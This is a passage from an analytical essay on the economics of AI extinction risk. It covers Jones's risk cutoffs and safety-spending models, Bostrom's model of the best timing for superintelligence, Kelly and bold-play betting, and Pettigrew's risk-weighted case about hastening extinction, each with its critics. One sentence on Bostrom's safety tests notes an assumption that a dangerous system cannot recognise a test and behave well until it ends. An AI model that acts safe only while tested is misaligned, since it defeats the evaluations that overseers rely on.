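These cutoffs are so much lower than Jones's because they imply a much higher value of life. Growiec and Prettner also give death a utility of zero, but they set the utility of life to zero at a subsistence level of consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, roughly the ratio if subsistence cost one dollar a year. With a γ of 1.5, people that far above subsistence have almost reached the upper limit of utility and have practically nothing left to gain from consuming more. At Jones's consumption of $40,000, a year of life would be worth about $17 million, compared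 with the $250,000 that he derives from American policy.

Using Jones's value of six, with everything else unchanged, raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16% at γ = 1.5, and from about 0.001% to nearly 8% at γ = 2. Growiec and Prettner describe their results as robust to a wide range of parameter choices, but they did not vary the value of life. Their comparison of γ values and their list of failures are informative, but the 0.28% figure deserves little weight until someone defends the value of life it assumes.

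### How much to spend on lowering the risk

If nobody can stop the development of AI, a planner can still pay to make it safer. Growiec and Prettner calculate that, with logarithmic utility and their other baseline assumptions, completely removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. In an economy that grows by 30% a year, this would leave people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. Removing a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of delayed extinction is worth giving up 25% of consumption.

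These prices are for complete safety, which is not available. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) also considers how much the spending would reduce the risk. It starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

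In the baseline case, AI carries a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. Counting a future population as large as the present one raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP.

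Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending could do little to reduce it. If spending were a fifth as effective as in the baseline, it would not be worth starting. The results therefore depend heavily on how well safety research works, which Jones assumes rather than estimates.

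The case for spending is still stronger than the case for any particular cutoff, because it doesn't depend on how good an AI-driven future would be and it holds even for people who care only about those now alive. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general.

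The economist Judith Chevalier agrees that society should invest significantly, but questions whether the loss from extinction equals the sum of the losses from all the individual deaths. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025) examines what governments pay to protect people from asteroids. By her estimate, about $3 billion of American spending cut the chance that an asteroid would wipe out the US population within ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That saves roughly 4,000 expected lives at about $0.75 million each, whereas Jones's method would value them at $7.5 million each. Her estimate treats any strike on American soil by a city-destroying asteroid as killing the whole population. Excluding those strikes raises the price to about $1.2 million per life, still far below Jones's figure.

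Low spending on asteroid defence might mean that people care less about extinction than the sum of individual deaths suggests. But Chevalier also considers two other possible explanations, that the public struggles to judge tiny probabilities and that each country hopes others will pay. A Pew survey she cites found that only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Her figures are better evidence of how little governments will probably spend on AI risk than of how much they should spend.

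### Whose γ?

The risk a planner accepts depends on whose γ the planner uses. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate much more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner share this worry because they think the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders and company heads, whose careers suggest an unusual appetite for risk and who may feel forced by their rivals to gamble. A few people with a γ near 1 could then accept a one-in-three risk on behalf of billions who would refuse anything above 5%.

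Income matters as well. With a γ of 2, a person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and would switch on Jones's AI at any hazard below 4% a year. A person who consumes twice the average would accept only hazards below 0.8%. Jones concludes that poor countries might be more willing to take the risk than rich ones. But the calculation fails at lower incomes. Below about $11,400 a year, the formula gives a year of life a value of less than a year's consumption, which makes no sense, since people would give up all of a year's consumption to be alive that year. Most of humanity lives below that level, so one γ and one American value of life cannot describe everybody.

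The models also give everyone an equal share of the gains. If only half the population gained infinite consumption and the rest stayed as they were, Jones's cutoff for a γ of 2 would fall from 7.1% to 3.7%. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that including inequality would make their planner more cautious.

A further difficulty is that γ describes both how people choose between risky investments and how evenly they spread consumption over their lives, and the models also apply it to the survival of the species. Growiec and Prettner warn that nobody knows whether people's attitudes to these things are related. A reckless investor, for example, might still be horrified by a 1% chance of extinction.

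People may also treat their own risk of death differently from the risk of human extinction, because their children could survive them but not an extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models how this difference affects patience. In the model, having children partly or fully offsets the effect of a person's own risk of death, but a higher risk of extinction always makes people discount the future more. As that risk grows, people have less reason to invest in reducing it, so a planner who simply copied their preferences would do the least when the risk was highest.

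*The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that the discount rate can account for any extra fear of extinction. That can work for a hazard that continues year after year, but not for an immediate one-time risk, because discounting doesn't change the weight of a loss that happens today.

Jones raises the most important of these problems in the conclusion of the 2023 paper. The planner in that paper treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to 10% of the population dying, as would someone who cares only about their own survival. Jones says the common instinct that extinction is worse could lead to lower cutoffs.

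The mortality results are most affected by this, because they weigh deaths from disease directly against the death of everyone. Jones writes in his slides, "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." If extinction carries an extra loss, beyond the individual deaths, as large as the whole value of the ordinary future, the cutoff falls from 4.9% to 2.5% with a γ of 2 and AI growth of 10%. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff falls from 29% to 17%.

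## Take the gamble: linear value and a losing status quo

Jones's planners accept some risk of extinction, but with a γ of 2 or more they accept very little unless AI also lengthens life. Two other arguments would allow far larger risks. The first is that value is linear, meaning that a world with twice as much good in it is twice as good, so nobody should refuse a favourable bet on it. The second is that refusing the bet also leads to a loss, so even a bet with poor odds may be the best option.

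### Twice as much good, twice as valuable

Bankman-Fried made the first argument about money. In the 2020 thread that Constantin quotes, he agreed that most people would not find a million dollars a hundred times as good as ten thousand. But he wanted to spend his money on problems like malaria, climate change and nuclear war, which cost trillions, far more than one person's fortune. "More good is more good," he told a podcast in April 2022. He guessed that donors could spend at least $100 billion before running out of useful things to do, and argued that they should therefore aim for the highest expected total even if they would probably fail.

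He was willing to stake less than his principle implied. Someone with linear utility would have bet a whole fortune on the 10,000-to-one gamble in that thread, but he would have staked only half. Within the CRRA family, that implies a γ of about 0.76, which is closer to logarithmic utility (γ = 1) than to linear utility (γ = 0).

The argument is good for a small donor. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* imagines a town where all 1,024 residents have a fatal parasite. A gold coin buys the cure for one resident, picked at random, and the town's benefactor has one coin. The pharmacist offers double or nothing with a 51% chance of winning. Each resident has a 1 in 1,024 chance of living if the benefactor buys one cure, and a 1 in 840 chance if the benefactor keeps betting everything until the money is lost or there is enough for everybody, so every resident should want the benefactor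 to gamble.

Large donors face the diminishing returns that Constantin described. The writer who gave the parasite example expects returns to diminish steeply for AI safety research but only mildly for the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The same writer would stake GiveWell's annual budget on a double-or-nothing bet with a 60% chance of winning, but not on one with a 51% chance.

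*Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* defends large stakes in another way. Gamblers usually count only the money they have now, although most also have future earnings and a family or a state to fall back on. For an even-money bet that wins 75% of the time, the Kelly stake is half of one's wealth. Counting future earnings worth 20% of current savings raises the stake to 60% of savings, and someone whose future earnings exceed their savings should bet all their savings.

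Neither defence applies to a civilization. The small donor can treat value as linear because their money is a tiny part of a larger pool, and the young gambler can risk going broke because their future earnings are not at stake. When humanity stakes its own survival, it stakes the whole pool and all its future earnings. That leaves only the moral claim that a second Earth adds as much value as the first, which no fact about betting supports or refutes.

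Many people who hear the claim reject it once they see where repetition leads. Demski argues in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, the essay Constantin answered, that they should also reject it for a single bet, because repetition doesn't affect expected value and so the problem must be the utility function. Buchak, however, allows in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* that a donor who wants to do the most good can still have good reason to avoid risk, and to split money between charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one.

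The author who defended risk neutrality for the infected town would not play Cowen's game with the Earth, because the author thinks a new life does not fully make up for a destroyed one and nearly everyone in the world would object to the bet. The author then made the offer harder to refuse, with a fair coin, a prize of a million Earths and a planetwide vote in which 60% agree to play, and admitted to having no answer.

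Bankman-Fried's own bets also lacked consent. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) quotes Judge Lewis Kaplan, who at the sentencing called him "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". Kaplan went on to say that the customers' funds were not Bankman-Fried's to use, and having linear utility would not have changed that.

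### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

The second case for gambling depends entirely on lives that Bankman-Fried thought replaceable. In the Conversations with Tyler interview, Cowen suggested that a Benthamite should see people as easy to replace, and Bankman-Fried agreed that this was why life extension research did not much appeal to him.

Bostrom makes the case for taking the gamble in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. By superintelligence he means, roughly, AI that far exceeds human ability. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient faces a small risk of death every day, and those risks add up to certain death. About 170,000 people die each day, and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless medicine changes radically,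 which superintelligence might make possible.

His first model compares launching such an AI immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everybody at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

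(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97%.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills us all at about 50%. In Bostrom's model, a launch at those odds would still raise average remaining life from 40 years to 700.

The 97% comes almost entirely from the assumed 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 33%, or 67% if those lives were also twice as good. When quality of life stays the same, the cutoff equals the proportion by which AI reduces the death rate. Jones's undiscounted planner followed the same rule in accepting a 50% risk for a halved death rate.

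### How long to wait for a better surgeon

A patient might do better to wait until the operation is safer. Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances, while one person in forty dies each year in the meantime. The best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the continuous rate at which that risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). A negative result means that launching at once is optimal in the model. The table applies the formula to several cases.

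| Yearly fall in risk | Delay if risk is now 20% | Delay if 50% | Delay if 95% | Risk at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 31 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and falls fairly slowly. If it falls fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls, most people would die before waiting helped them. (An earlier model by Binder weighs waiting against extinction from other causes instead of individual deaths.) As the last column shows, when safety improves by 10% a year, this planner launches as soon as the risk is down to 19%, slightly above the one-in-six risk of Russian roulette.

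Bostrom then refines the simple model, in which the best delay is 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens the delay to 11.3 years, because the distant centuries that AI might add count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the best delay drops to 6.7 years. Making utility concave in the total amount of life as well raises it to 8.4 years, with a 21% risk at launch.

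Discounting matters much more when the risk falls slowly. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, a planner who doesn't discount launches today, but one who discounts at 3% waits 29 years.

Bostrom's last refinement uses a γ of 0.26, while Jones's cautious cases use 2 or 3. Jones's γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people, whereas Bostrom's measures how quickly extra life does. Bostrom takes his figure from studies in health economics, which mostly support values between 0.15 and 0.35.

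Even so, 0.26 implies a high tolerance for risk. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Someone with a γ of 0.26 would also refuse, but would accept the gamble if the chance of death were 40%. Researchers estimated these values from choices about ordinary human lifespans, so applying them to 1,400 years is a long extrapolation. In the simple launch-or-never model, the cutoff falls from 97% to 93% with a γ of 0.26, to 30% with a γ of 0.9, and to zero with a γ of 1. The high cutoffs depend on the value of life continuing to rise long after the first century.

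The best launch date also depends on how long a person has left to live. With the same 50% risk and 10% yearly improvement, and no discounting, someone with ten years left does best if the launch comes in about four months, while someone with sixty years left would prefer to wait about 13 years. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or ill have less to lose and more to gain, so a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should favor an earlier launch.

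### Move fast, then pause

In the models so far, somebody could launch a superintelligence today. In his later models, Bostrom separates the years before such a system exists from the pause that its developers might take once they have it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers could then study it and use it to help them. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then a slowdown as the tractable problems run out.

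If he is right, a year of delay at the end of development is worth more than a year of delay now. The best pause in his scenarios usually lasts between a few months and a few years, and in some of them it is better to speed up development to reach that stage sooner. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

One version adds safety tests. The developers initially think the risk could be anything from 1% to 99%, and they run a new test each time their work has cut it by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails such a test 30% of the time. The best policy is to launch soon after a run of passes and wait after failures, so most launches come within a year or two unless the system was very dangerous at the start. These tests can identify a terrible system but can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. This version also assumes that a dangerous system cannot recognise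 a test and behave well until it is over.

The advice works only if somebody can pause before the last stage. Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer gives up some of its lead to work on safety, but he says that the lead is only a few months and that nobody is sure who holds it. A developer that rushed towards the last stage and then could not pause would bring the danger closer and miss the safest part of the plan.

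Bostrom also lists many ways government pauses could backfire. They might push the work into secret or military programmes, or let computing power build up so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. A pause might also harden into a permanent ban. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause now would become permanent, because AI progress depends on enormous investment, a pause would frighten investors away, and the momentum would be very hard to rebuild. wolajacy therefore thinks that this is perhaps the best chance humanity will ever get to build superintelligence, and that never building it would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

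If a pause were certain to become permanent, the 97% cutoff would apply again. But a permanent pause has to be fairly likely to justify launching now. In the case with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, launching now gives an average of 700 more years of life, and waiting 9.4 years gives about 910. Waiting is better unless the pause has more than about a 24% chance of becoming permanent.

### Only people now alive

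In this paper, Bostrom's figures count only people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He leaves for future work the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might be born later. In his model, human extinction therefore means eight billion deaths and no further loss.

A footnote in the paper allows the risk to stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the others 1,400 years would then count the same as a 97% chance of killing everyone. Both are acceptable under the model because average remaining life rises from 40 years to 42. This leaves out the fact that the first would leave 240 million people to carry on, while the second would probably leave nobody. Most people would think the certain massacre monstrous, and many would think the gamble even worse.

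The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the choice of perspective especially odd in Bostrom, whose earlier work made the far future central to thinking about extinction. Häggström accuses him of writing a paper that readers will take as a case for racing ahead, while leaving himself able to answer critics that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström also thinks the model misdescribes the people it does count. He says that ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would not answer 95%, 20%, or even 1%. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone took such a step, and he points out that the paper never discusses consent.

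Bostrom replied to similar complaints on the forum where he posted the paper. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He added that ethics is complicated enough to be worth examining one piece at a time. He conceded that people might well quote the paper in the way his critics feared. He also argued that governments are closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people, and that they spend far less on preventing climate change than on today's amenities.

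The last reply is true, but it does not justify leaving future people out. Someone can care much less about future generations than about the living and still care a good deal whether they exist. One commenter suggested supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, this small concern for the future would lead them to wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, cutting the risk at launch by about two thirds, from 19% to about 6%. That is still far above the levels that Russell or Ord would accept.

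Other commenters said that the paper treats superintelligence as the only way to avoid dying of old age, when ordinary biotechnology might also extend lives and people might preserve their brains in the hope of later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer delay, though he thought progress on longevity had been slow and the social obstacles to brain preservation formidable. He wrote in the paper that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because fewer people would die in that time than now die in ten. The case for hurrying is strongest for someone who expects medicine to stagnate without superintelligence.

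The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. Several commenters thought that a badly designed AI, or a few people in control of a good one, could inflict something worse. If so, the gamble would need much better odds to be worth taking, as surgery would for a patient who feared waking in permanent agony.

### Bold play

In *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved a theorem that supports the intuition that a losing player should take bigger risks. Suppose a gambler has 10 units of money and needs 20 by morning to pay a debt, so that 19 units are no more use than none. If the casino pays even money and each bet wins less than half the time, no system gives a better chance of reaching 20 than bold play, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target when that is less.

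The table shows the chance of reaching 20 units before going broke.

| Chance of winning each bet | One bet of 10 units | Bets of 5 units | Bets of 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |

At 45% odds, the casino takes an average of 10% of every unit staked. The bold gambler stakes all 10 units once and loses 1 on average. A gambler who bets one unit at a time makes an average of about 76 bets before reaching 20 units or zero, and loses nearly 8 units on average. At 55% odds, the same one-unit bets make money on average, and half-unit bets would raise the chance of reaching 20 units to 98%.

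The infected town was on the favourable side of this line. A benefactor who starts with one coin and has a 51% chance of winning each bet has a 1 in 840 chance of saving everyone by staking everything ten times in a row. But a commenter pointed out that a benefactor who bets one coin at a time, with no limit on the number of bets, reaches the target of 1,024 coins about 4% of the time. That makes success more than thirty times as likely, so a benefactor who wants to save the most lives should bet this way. All-in betting is best there only if the pharmacist will soon stop playing. So even linear value doesn't always favour the boldest bet when there is a fixed target and plenty of time.

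### Which gambler humanity resembles

Bostrom's patient is like a gambler facing bad odds. Each year of waiting is another small losing bet, and the patient cannot win by making more of them. This fairly describes people now alive, considered individually, because without a medical revolution almost none of them will be alive in a hundred years.

The species is in a different position, since its members die and others replace them. If only its survival counts, and a successful gamble would end every other danger, the highest acceptable risk equals the chance that humanity would eventually be lost without the gamble. Somebody who thinks that chance is 90% should accept an 80% risk from AI. Under the figures that Ord used to illustrate his risk budget, the chance is about 9.5%, so even the lowest of the AI executives' estimates, 10%, would be slightly too high, and Irving's 50% would be more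 than five times the limit. Surveys of experts about doom from AI are therefore not enough for this argument, which also needs an estimate of the chance that humanity would be lost without the gamble.

The possibility of waiting lowers the acceptable risk further. Suppose a century of research would cut the chance that building superintelligence causes extinction from 20% to 5%. Launching now gives humanity an 80% chance of survival. Waiting gives it a 95% chance if it gets through the century, so waiting is better unless other threats have more than about a 16% chance of causing extinction in that time. Someone who cares only about living to see the result would launch now, because they would almost certainly die during a century's wait.

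Two assumptions of the theorem also fit humanity badly. Dubins and Savage's gambler plays at fixed odds, but safety research might improve humanity's odds, and a gambler who expects better odds later has a reason to wait. Their gambler also gets nothing from falling short of the target. A civilization that never built superintelligence could still have thousands of years of ordinary human lives, and anyone who values those lives has more to lose from a bold bet than the gambler does.

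## How bad extinction is in each model

How much humanity can lose from a bold bet depends on the value a model gives to extinction. That value also explains why Kelly's gambler and one of Jones's planners choose so differently, even though both judge outcomes by a logarithm. The gambler never stakes everything, even with a 99% chance of winning, while the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to make people 55 times richer.

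In the Kelly model, ruin means zero wealth. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no prize can make up for even a tiny chance of ruin. Jones assigns extinction a utility of 0 directly, rather than treating it as zero consumption. With logarithmic utility, a life at consumption c has a utility of 6 + ln c, where today's American average counts as 1. Extinction is therefore as bad as living on e^−6, or about 0.25%, of today's consumption, which is about $100 a year out of $40,000.

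Nobody could live on $100 a year, but the comparison shows the effect of assigning extinction a utility of zero. For Jones's planner, risking extinction is like betting 99.75% of one's wealth and keeping the rest. Losing would be terrible, but the loss is finite, so a large enough gain can justify the risk.

### A rule for a single gamble

Suppose a planner can take one gamble, which kills everyone with probability x and otherwise multiplies everyone's consumption by M. If the planner declines, nothing changes. Jones does not set out this case, but a rule for it follows from the same utility function. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − x)(6 + ln M) is greater than 6, which means

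x < ln M / (6 + ln M).

For a 55-fold gain, ln M is about 4 and the winners' utility, 6 + ln M, is about 10, so the risk cutoff is 4/10, or 40%. With a γ of 2, the winners' utility is 7 − 1/M, and with a γ of 3 it is 6.5 − 1/(2M²). The table gives the resulting cutoffs.

| Gain in consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10-fold | 28% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
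| 55-fold | 40% | 14.1% | 7.7% |
| Million-fold | 70% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

With a γ of 2, a prize can add at most 1 to the present utility of 6, so the cutoff never exceeds 1/7. With a γ of 3, a prize can add at most 0.5, so the cutoff never exceeds 1/13.

Jones's own figures are lower, for a different reason in each of the two models. In the simpler model, a planner with logarithmic utility chooses when to stop the AI. The planner stops at a total risk of 33%, where expected utility peaks at 0.67 × 10 = 6.7. A planner who had to take the whole 55-fold gain or nothing would accept a risk of up to 40%, where expected utility is back at 6. In the richer model, the ordinary growth expected without AI halves the limit of 1/7 to 1/14, which is Jones's 7.1% for infinite consumption, and cuts the limit of 1/13 to 1/39, or 2.6%.

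Extinction is equally bad at every γ in these models, because Jones sets the constant ū so that life today has a utility of 6 for every planner. Planners with a higher γ are more cautious because they have less to gain from higher consumption. They also equate extinction with a milder level of poverty. With a γ of 2, extinction is as bad as living on about $5,700 a year, and with a γ of 3, about $11,100. Billions of people live on less than that, and few of them would say their lives are no better than extinction. This doesn't affect Jones's tables, where consumption never falls below today's level, but it makes the same functions unsuitable for comparing extinction with a collapse that leaves the survivors poor.

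The worse extinction is, the more Jones's planner behaves like Kelly's gambler. With logarithmic utility and a loss of 60 instead of 6, the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 1.1% to double consumption and 6.3% to multiply it by 55. With a loss of 600, these cutoffs fall to 0.12% and 0.66%. Only an infinite loss brings them to zero. Russell's limit of one in 100 million is still consistent with a finite loss. The same planner would apply it to a doubling of consumption if extinction were about 12 million times as bad as Jones assumes.

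Counting future people does not by itself make the loss larger relative to the gain, because they share in the gain if the gamble succeeds. In the one-shot rule, their number multiplies both the gain and the loss, so it cancels. They give a planner more reason for caution if the gamble offers them less than extinction would take away, for example because they would have become rich without it. In the later paper on safety spending, Jones says that choosing how much weight to give future generations raises "complicated philosophical issues".

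### When ruin comes before zero

A gambler who always bets a fixed fraction of their capital never reaches zero, but can still lose nearly all of it. *Hedging in Sequential Experiments* (2024) describes an investigator who bets on a coin that favours them, loses three times in a row, and has an eighth of the starting capital left. An investigator with a limited budget may consider this ruin. Similarly, a civilization might pass a point of no return while many people are still alive.

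In *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026) analyse a gambler who chooses one fraction of wealth to stake in every round, aiming to maximise the expected logarithm of final wealth. If wealth falls to a threshold L, play stops for good and the gambler is left with a smaller sum, S. In the main numerical example, L is 100, S is 10, the game lasts 50 rounds, and each bet pays even money and wins 55% of the time. Without the threshold, the Kelly stake would be 10% of wealth.

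When wealth moves continuously, they prove, the best stake is always below the Kelly stake if the gambler could reach the threshold before the game ends. The proof can be put in terms of the expected logarithm of final wealth, measured from the threshold, which equals

d + m × (expected time in play) − c × (probability of reaching the threshold).

Here d is ln(W₀/L), the gambler's starting distance from the threshold, m is the growth rate for the chosen stake, and c is ln(L/S), the size of the final drop. The Kelly stake maximizes m, so a slightly smaller stake barely reduces growth. The smaller stake also keeps the gambler in play longer and makes the threshold harder to reach, so the total goes up.

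The reduction is large near the threshold and negligible far from it. In a very long game with the 55% bet, a gambler who starts with 7.4 times the threshold should stake 8.3%, and one with 2.7 times should stake 6.8%. An economist who didn't know about the threshold would mistake this caution for a stronger dislike of risk. A gambler with logarithmic utility who staked 5% would appear to have a γ of 2 under the conversion formula that Zhang and colleagues use.

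If something similar happens in real life, some estimates of γ partly measure how close people are to bankruptcy. A planner who used those estimates to value a richer future would underestimate the gains. The paper shows that this could happen, but not how often it does.

S, the sum left after the gambler reaches the threshold, works much like the utility of extinction in Jones's model. The smaller S is, the larger the drop and the less the gambler should stake in a game of moderate length. If S were zero, the drop would be infinite, and in continuous time the gambler would do best to stake nothing.

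In a very long game, however, the best stake stops depending on S, as long as S is above zero. The drop happens at most once, while the logarithm of wealth keeps growing for as long as play continues, so any finite drop eventually becomes small by comparison. This is a poor reason to be relaxed about extinction, because it relies on gains that accumulate forever, which they would not do under a utility function with a ceiling. The gambler also has to fix one stake for the whole game, whereas a civilization might become more careful as it neared extinction.

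The theorem has an exception when wealth moves in jumps. Suppose a gambler has 105, the threshold is 100, and anyone who falls below it receives 90. Losing one bet at a stake of 22% would leave the gambler with about 82, but the gambler receives 90 instead. When the drop is this small, from 100 to 90, the best stake can be higher than the Kelly stake in a narrow range just above the threshold. Zhang and colleagues compare this with limited liability, which protects a company's owners from part of its losses.

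### Outcomes worse than extinction

If some futures are worse than no future at all, extinction likewise limits how bad things can get, and a planner may then have reason to move towards it.

Futures worse than extinction make a gamble on AI less attractive under the one-shot rule. Suppose one failure in ten leaves everyone alive in a state as bad as present life is good, with a utility of −6. With logarithmic utility, the cutoff for a 55-fold gain falls only from 40% to 38%. If that state were a hundred times worse, the cutoff would fall to about 6%.

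But refusing a gamble also leaves a future that could go badly. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) applies this thought to human extinction. Longtermists hold that improving the long-run future is among the most urgent moral priorities, and they usually argue that preventing extinction has enormous expected value. Pettigrew accepts their way of valuing outcomes and changes only their attitude to risk. He imagines a donor choosing between a charity that lowers the risk of extinction and one that works towards a painless end to humanity. Either can change the probability of extinction by one in 100,000.

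He measures value in years of extremely happy life and considers four futures. The last column shows the weight a moderately risk-averse donor gives each one.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

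The weights come from risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that Buchak developed. It ranks the outcomes and gives each one the weight

R(chance of doing at least this well) − R(chance of doing better).

If R(x) = x, the weights are ordinary probabilities. Pettigrew uses R(x) = x^1.5, which moves weight from the best outcomes to the worst. A donor with this attitude would consider an even chance of 100 happy years or none to be worth about 35 happy years instead of 50. Every extra happy year still counts the same, so the caution comes from the weights and not from concave utility.

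Preventing extinction raises the chances of the long happy future and the long miserable one by the same proportion. Under ordinary expected value, this is worth about a billion happy years, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. Under the risk-averse weights, the miserable future counts almost five times as heavily as the happy one, so the donor should support the charity that works towards extinction.

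Pettigrew also offers an argument aimed at people who are not risk-averse. Eight hikers are roped together below a dangerous stretch, and the leader must decide for all of them whether to go on. Five would go on and three would turn back, although they don't differ in how much they care about reaching the summit or avoiding injury. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because someone who may harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, so on this view a donor acting for humanity should be too. Pettigrew doesn't recommend giving money to end humanity. He expects many readers to conclude that the longtermists' values must be wrong, and says he doesn't know which conclusion to draw.

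He finds that the result holds across a wide range of extinction probabilities, but it is much more sensitive to other assumptions. He reports that the donor switches back to preventing extinction if the long happy future is worth between two and three times its assumed value. The donor also switches back if the long miserable future has a probability below about one in 24 million instead of one in ten million, and nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely enough to distinguish the two.

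Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, make a more practical objection. A donor who fears a long miserable future can try to prevent it directly, for example by working against permanent tyranny. Moving probability from misery to a better future always beats moving the same amount from misery to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. They add that few people would agree to die out voluntarily, so realistic ways of hastening extinction, such as war or reckless work on AI, would probably also make a miserable future more likely. These are strong objections to acting on Pettigrew's conclusion, but they don't show that extinction is the worst outcome.

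They also think that a duty not to expose others to a serious risk of harm without their consent is a simpler explanation of why many people would want the hikers' leader to turn back. They do not claim that this duty exists, only that it fits popular intuitions better than giving extra weight to the cautious. Future people raise a further difficulty, because today's choices affect who will exist and how those people will feel about risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who could have a child now, with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or a different child later, with a merely satisfied life for certain. The first child would grow up cautious and the second would grow up to love risk, so whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk favours the other choice. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) argues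 for the related conclusion that no known way of combining people's attitudes to risk both respects them and gives acceptable results when the population can vary.

### Where the number comes from

Kelly's theory doesn't include a judgment about how bad ruin is. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) defines ruin as zero wealth and considers only betting methods that make it impossible, so the value of ruin never matters. Kelly's formula gives ruin a growth rate of minus infinity, but this implies something about how bad human extinction is only if we also assume that long-run growth determines how good or bad a civilization's history is.

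Ergodicity economics has the same gap, because its growth rates compare only histories that continue. Peters and his colleagues can explain why a second Earth in another universe does not help people who have lost this one. They would need a further premise to say how bad it is that those people die, or that their descendants never live.

Ethical theories do supply such a premise, but they differ even on whether extinction would be a loss. *Optimal longevity of a dynasty* (2024) shows how easily a modeller can assume an answer by accident. If γ is above 1 and the modeller adds no constant such as Jones's ū, the standard formula c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is negative at every level of consumption. A planner who counts non-existence as zero would then end the population at once, however rich it was. The paper also considers a critical level, the standard a life must reach before adding it makes the world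 better. Generations below that level count against a population's survival, even if their members are glad to be alive.

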